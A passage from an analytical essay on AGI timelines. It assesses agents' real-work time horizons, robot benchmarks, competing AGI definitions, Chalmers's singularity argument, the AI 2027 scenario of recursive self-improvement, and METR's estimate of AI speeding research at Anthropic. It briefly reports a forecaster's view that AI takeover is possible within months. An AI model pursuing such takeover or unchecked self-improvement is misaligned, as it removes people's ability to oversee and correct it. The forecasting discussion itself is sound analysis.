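Companies' records of how their own staff use AI show much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's chart. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

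The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from models' scores on other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. Researchers may also give their agents some tasks that nobody could complete.

A simpler comparison uses success rates close to 50%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. At METR's doubling time, the horizon grows ninefold in 11 months, so AI's performance on real work might be about a year behind its performance on the benchmark. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI could hold a job.

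The same figures give a clue about why agents fail. Suppose they made random slips, with a 20% chance of a fatal one in every 12 minutes of work. A three-hour task contains fifteen such periods, so agents would complete it only

0.8<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.5%

of the time, not 46%. Either they recover from many mistakes or their failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work. OpenAI's data support the second explanation, at least in part. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

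A manager can work around this by giving agents only the work they do well. The problem is more serious for Kurzweil's definition, which also covers the work they do badly.

Tests outside the AI companies support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. But Epoch AI's staff are specialists, so this is stronger evidence that the models fall short of Kurzweil's "educated human" than that they fall short of Legg's minimal AGI. The evidence against minimal AGI is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Failing more than a quarter of such tasks would be unacceptable in many office jobs.

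### Physical work

Unlike these definitions, several others require a robot. Grace and colleagues asked in their surveys about every task that human workers perform, and one of Marcus's five tests is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. A model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

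GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks it performed perfectly: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Across all models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The abacus and the piano need correct reasoning and a precise touch on a rigid object. Clothes are harder because they change shape when a robot picks them up.

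AI models have also quickly become better at operating real robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports tests in which the robotics company XDOF had models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, thirty times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The newer model could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, although no model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

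In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks at which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% three months later. It had risen only eight percentage points in the whole year before August. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

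Brooks had argued that robots would need enormous amounts of touch data to use their hands skillfully. The laundry results are consistent with that, but they improved so quickly that the long delay he expected seems less likely than it did a year ago. Three months of improvement is too little to extrapolate to 2029.

### Is any definition already met?

The best argument that AGI has arrived is that the term was meant only to exclude programs confined to one kind of task. A single model can now write software, control a robot it has never used before and hold a conversation on almost any subject. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Almost no educated person could have done Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. If AGI means AI able to learn and perform a wide range of cognitive tasks,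 these models qualify.

GPT-4.5 also meets the threshold in Turing's own forecast. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Jones and Bergen's judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine 27% of the time with its persona and 64% of the time without it.

The best argument on the other side is that a person who can do a job can usually be left to do it, whereas an agent that completes 46% of its assignments needs someone to check which ones it completed. For work that requires judgement, checking can take nearly as long as doing the work. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities and judged the results.

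Learning on the job is another weakness. An employee who is mediocre in the first week may be excellent after a year of experience. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it has to rely on written notes. These can work very well, and Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with saved reasoning. They did not help much with the dishwasher, where every model was still unreliable after five practice sessions. Developers may find that better notes are enough for most office work, but short tests can't show how a model would perform after a year in the same job.

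| Whose definition | What it requires | State of AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast | Questioners identify the machine at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Met by 2025 |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | Pass the wager's two-hour interviews | Undecided; the bet runs until the end of 2029 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and no weak point found in months of searching | Close on short tasks, but with known weaknesses in computer use and learning |
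| Kurzweil, 2024 | Any cognitive task an educated human can do | Not met, because models fall short at specialist work that requires judgement |
| Legg, full AGI | The whole range of human cognition, including its greatest achievements | Approached in mathematics, not met overall |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met, and furthest away in physical work |

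Kurzweil and Legg therefore cannot claim success yet, but neither forecast has failed, since Kurzweil has three more years and Legg gave only even odds for 2028.

### Who is moving the line?

AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop regarding a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. If they are right, sceptics will deny that human-level AI has arrived whatever it can do. The complaint doesn't fit Kapor well, because he set his terms in 2002 and said then that a perfect college-entrance score would not impress him. Marcus also published his tests in advance, but he was less consistent in 2026, when he compared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Deep Blue's chess, although one of his own tests of AGI was to turn arbitrary proofs into computer-checked form. However, he had required AI to pass three of his five tests, so one impressive result is not enough.

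Optimists face the opposite charge, that they lower the bar as their dates approach. In 2014 Kurzweil rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, although accepting it would have made his prediction for 2029 correct fifteen years early. The definition he gave in 2024 is also harder to meet than a conversation test. His deadline is easier to criticize, because he has said that a machine that passed in 2033 would make him "essentially correct".

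Legg's "minimal" AGI sounds like a weaker claim than the "roughly human level AGI" he forecast in 2009 without defining it closely, but its condition of months of hostile testing is stricter than anything in his original post. OpenAI's research intern is a better example of a lenient standard, since the company set the goal, defined it and measured its own success. Two months later, its second *Research acceleration* post described agents' performance as uneven.

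The two sides may sometimes disagree only about what counts as AGI, not about the technology. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's estimate of three to six more years would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. A sceptic who uses "AGI" only for the full version could accept all of Legg's estimates and still predict that AGI won't arrive by 2029.

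## Would human-level AI lead quickly to a singularity?

Kurzweil expects the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI, whereas Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could far surpass people. Someone can expect human-level AI soon without accepting either view. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth unlikely. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he expected far greater intelligence within decades of human-level AI.

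### The argument and its weakest premise

Chalmers's argument has three premises: people will build human-level AI, this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will soon lead to superintelligence. Each premise assumes that no disaster, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops capable designers from using their abilities.

Whether AI can progress beyond human level depends on how people reach that level. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain may not be extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is more likely to be extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Language models came from machine learning, so progress beyond human level looks more plausible than it would if the software had come from brain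 research.

The step to superintelligence is harder to defend. Good's chain of machines, each designing a better one, requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Gains might also shrink, with a 10% improvement leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total would then approach

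1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so an endless series of improvements would add only about 21%.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains make the argument unsound. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes shrinking gains. This definition keeps the argument logically valid, but designers may not achieve a gain that large every time.

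Chalmers also showed that the argument works with any ability that makes it easier to build systems with more of that ability, not only with general intelligence. He suggests programming as an example. A system could be good enough at programming and still be below human level in other respects. AI that automates AI research might therefore arrive before AI that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and an explosion could begin before AI meets the stricter definitions of human level. Other abilities would improve along with programming only to the extent that they depend on it.

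### When growth runs away and when it fades

Whether improvement speeds up or slows down depends on two quantities: how much faster each improvement makes research, and how much harder the next improvement is. Suppose that each improvement makes AI researchers 1.5 times as fast, and that the first one takes 12 months. If the next takes 1.2 times as much work, it will be finished in

12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months.

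The table continues this calculation for three rates at which the work could get harder.

| Work needed for each improvement, compared with the last | Time for the second improvement | Time for the first ten | Time for the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 9.6 months | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.8 times as much | 14.4 months | 26 years | 161 years |

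In the top row, an infinite number of improvements would take only five years, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit, would have to stop the growth. In the middle row, research speed grows by half every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the bottom row, improvement never stops but soon becomes too slow to matter.

Research gets harder in all three cases, so a sceptic has to show that the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' speed, not just that the easy discoveries come first. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake raises the same problem for human researchers. Nobody has a reliable measure of either rate for AI.

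In his 2011 interview, Legg expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it up to something significantly superhuman, after which it would probably start improving itself. He said this "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. His forecast for the late 2020s covers only human-level AI.

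### What could slow it down

Walsh gave six arguments against a singularity. One is that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. This is a good answer to people who rely on hardware trends alone, but it is weaker once a system can do research, because a faster system would then do more of it.

Another argument, which Walsh considered among the strongest, is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. By 2016, deep learning had made speech recognition programs much better, but people, not those programs, had improved deep learning itself. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that new models were instrumental in their own development, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Walsh's distinction still holds, but programming is a task that can also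 be used to improve AI.

Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special threshold, and argued that physical laws and the difficulty of some computations limit any machine. Such limits exist, but they would prevent a singularity only if they were close to human ability, and Walsh admitted there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six arguments and reached similar conclusions, but gave more weight to the possibility that a singularity will happen.

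A more practical obstacle is that AI researchers have to run experiments. Suppose that a project spends 40% of its time waiting for results. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still be only

1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

More computers would shorten the wait, but manufacturers need time to build them. 80,000 Hours adds that the AI industry has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. By about 2032, it may use so large a share of them that further growth would require new factories and power stations. An explosion that depended on fast-growing inputs would then be harder to start.

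### Two scenarios with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes AI's development year by year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote a later scenario with Kokotajlo, so his praise is not independent. Some of the expected harms were slower to appear. Second Thoughts quotes a later admission that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

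Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI and beyond but stopped at 2026. The post is therefore good evidence that he could foresee several years of rapid progress, but it provides no evidence about runaway progress.

He continued the story with four co-authors after leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up its own research. The route to superintelligence has three stages:

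1. In March 2027 the company has AI that programs better than its best engineers, and runs many copies at once. Progress in algorithms becomes about four times as fast. It doesn't speed up more because the company still needs computing power for experiments and people to choose them.
2. AI then acquires "research taste", the judgement to pick promising experiments and interpret the results. It becomes better at AI research than any person, which removes the need for human researchers.
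3. These AI researchers design better AI researchers, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

The scenario thus assumes that diminishing returns and shortages of computing power slow the process without stopping it. The last two stages belong in the top row of the table above.

*AI 2027* treats 2027 as the single most likely year, but its authors' medians were somewhat later. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected superhuman programming about a year and a half later than in the story. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the authors, explains that the timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

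### How AI 2027 has fared

In its February 2026 review, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The largest benchmark shortfall was in fixing real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Averaging the pace across individual predictions gives 75% instead, mostly because nearly half of them concerned computing power, which grew roughly as expected.

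The descriptions of 2025 were mostly accurate. Agents that could order a meal or edit a spreadsheet appeared but were not widely used, while programming agents became valuable tools. The authors overestimated the leading company's lead over its competitors, which they had put at three to nine months and later estimated at two months at most. They graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but they published the numbers they got wrong and pointed out an error in one of their original graphs.

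The scenario forecast that the leading company would have annual revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. A member of the project wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that revenue was running ahead of the scenario and that valuations had roughly caught up. But programming ability seems to be behind. One version of the forecast had AI completing tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability, while METR's figure for public models was 27 hours at 50% reliability.

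The most important figure is the scenario's forecast that AI will make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, the one for this speed-up was among the worst, partly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. By November 2026, they thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

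Forecasts moved later in 2025 and then sharply earlier in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus date for strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Models trained to reason about mathematics and programming did not become equally good at less clearly defined work, such as organising an event, though many people had hoped early that year that they would. More than two-thirds of the improvement in these models came from letting them think for longer, and there were too few chips to repeat an increase of that size.

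AI 2027 also corrected a mistake in its model, which had not allowed for improvements becoming harder to find as AI advances. The correction moved its dates one to two years later. The rows of the table above differ in how much harder improvements become to find. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the original model, had expected slower progress from the beginning because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. According to FutureSearch, AI 2027's forecasts moved closer to the group's own in 2025 and "snapped back" early in 2026.

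| When | Whose forecast | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metaculus | Strong AGI | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
| Turn of 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI | 50% before 2029 |
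| November 2026 | Kokotajlo and his co-authors | The same | Likely in 2027 |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then Anthropic and OpenAI had released major new models on the same day, and programmers said agents had transformed their work. 80,000 Hours warned that both swings in opinion had probably gone too far, and that models might merely have become useful enough for wide adoption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had started.

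In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had become dissatisfied with forecasting from time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, because nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers' work.

The large change came in November, after METR estimated how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that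 AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They supported the new date with several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the help that staff said they got from AI gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their older model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. The agreement between these methods adds only limited support, because several of them rely on evidence from Anthropic. The forecasters also could not confidently explain why their model had been so wrong in August.

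Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". According to the same post, Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thought an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months.

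### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the result. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. A doubling of which AI accounts for 80% gives

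2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7,

the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on the growth of computing power, which AI does little to speed up in the short run. If better algorithms normally account for half of progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as usual for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

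The estimate is fragile, however. It comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration too, it contributes a factor of only about 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

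Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained in a new way. METR itself thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, although it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the overall change.

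Doubling the pace of AI progress would lead to an explosion only if the pace kept rising. If progress stayed at twice its old speed, ten years of ordinary progress would take five. If the speed-up doubled every year, from 2 to 4 to 8, the same progress would take just over two years. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a single estimate of the current pace cannot show how long it will keep rising.

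### Research taste, programming and the wider economy

AI 2027's second stage depends on research taste, which is hard to measure. In the runs of Lifland and colleagues' model that matched METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. They inferred this from the speed-up and did not test it directly.

Better taste in choosing experiments would weaken the objection that experiments hold research back, because AI would need fewer of them. In the earlier example, waiting for results limited the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. If better choices halved the waiting, the limit would rise to 5.

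Evidence about programmers is more direct but inconsistent. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

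Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the study with later tools, developers from the first group took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true benefit may be larger, because the study probably missed some of the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. The tools have also improved since then.

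Most other workplaces have changed more slowly. According to 80,000 Hours, the gap between what models could do in demonstrations and how much they changed ordinary work grew in the second half of 2025. Patel said models were becoming more impressive as fast as forecasters who expected human-level AI early had predicted, but more useful only as fast as those who expected it late had predicted. By February 2026 customers were willing to pay much more for AI's help, but the most consistent reports of great change came from programmers, whose results are easy to check.

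Slow change in most workplaces is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few companies whose researchers make up a tiny part of the workforce. Most other businesses would have to reorganise their work before they benefited, and many would still need people or robots for physical tasks. National productivity could therefore look ordinary until after an intelligence explosion had begun.
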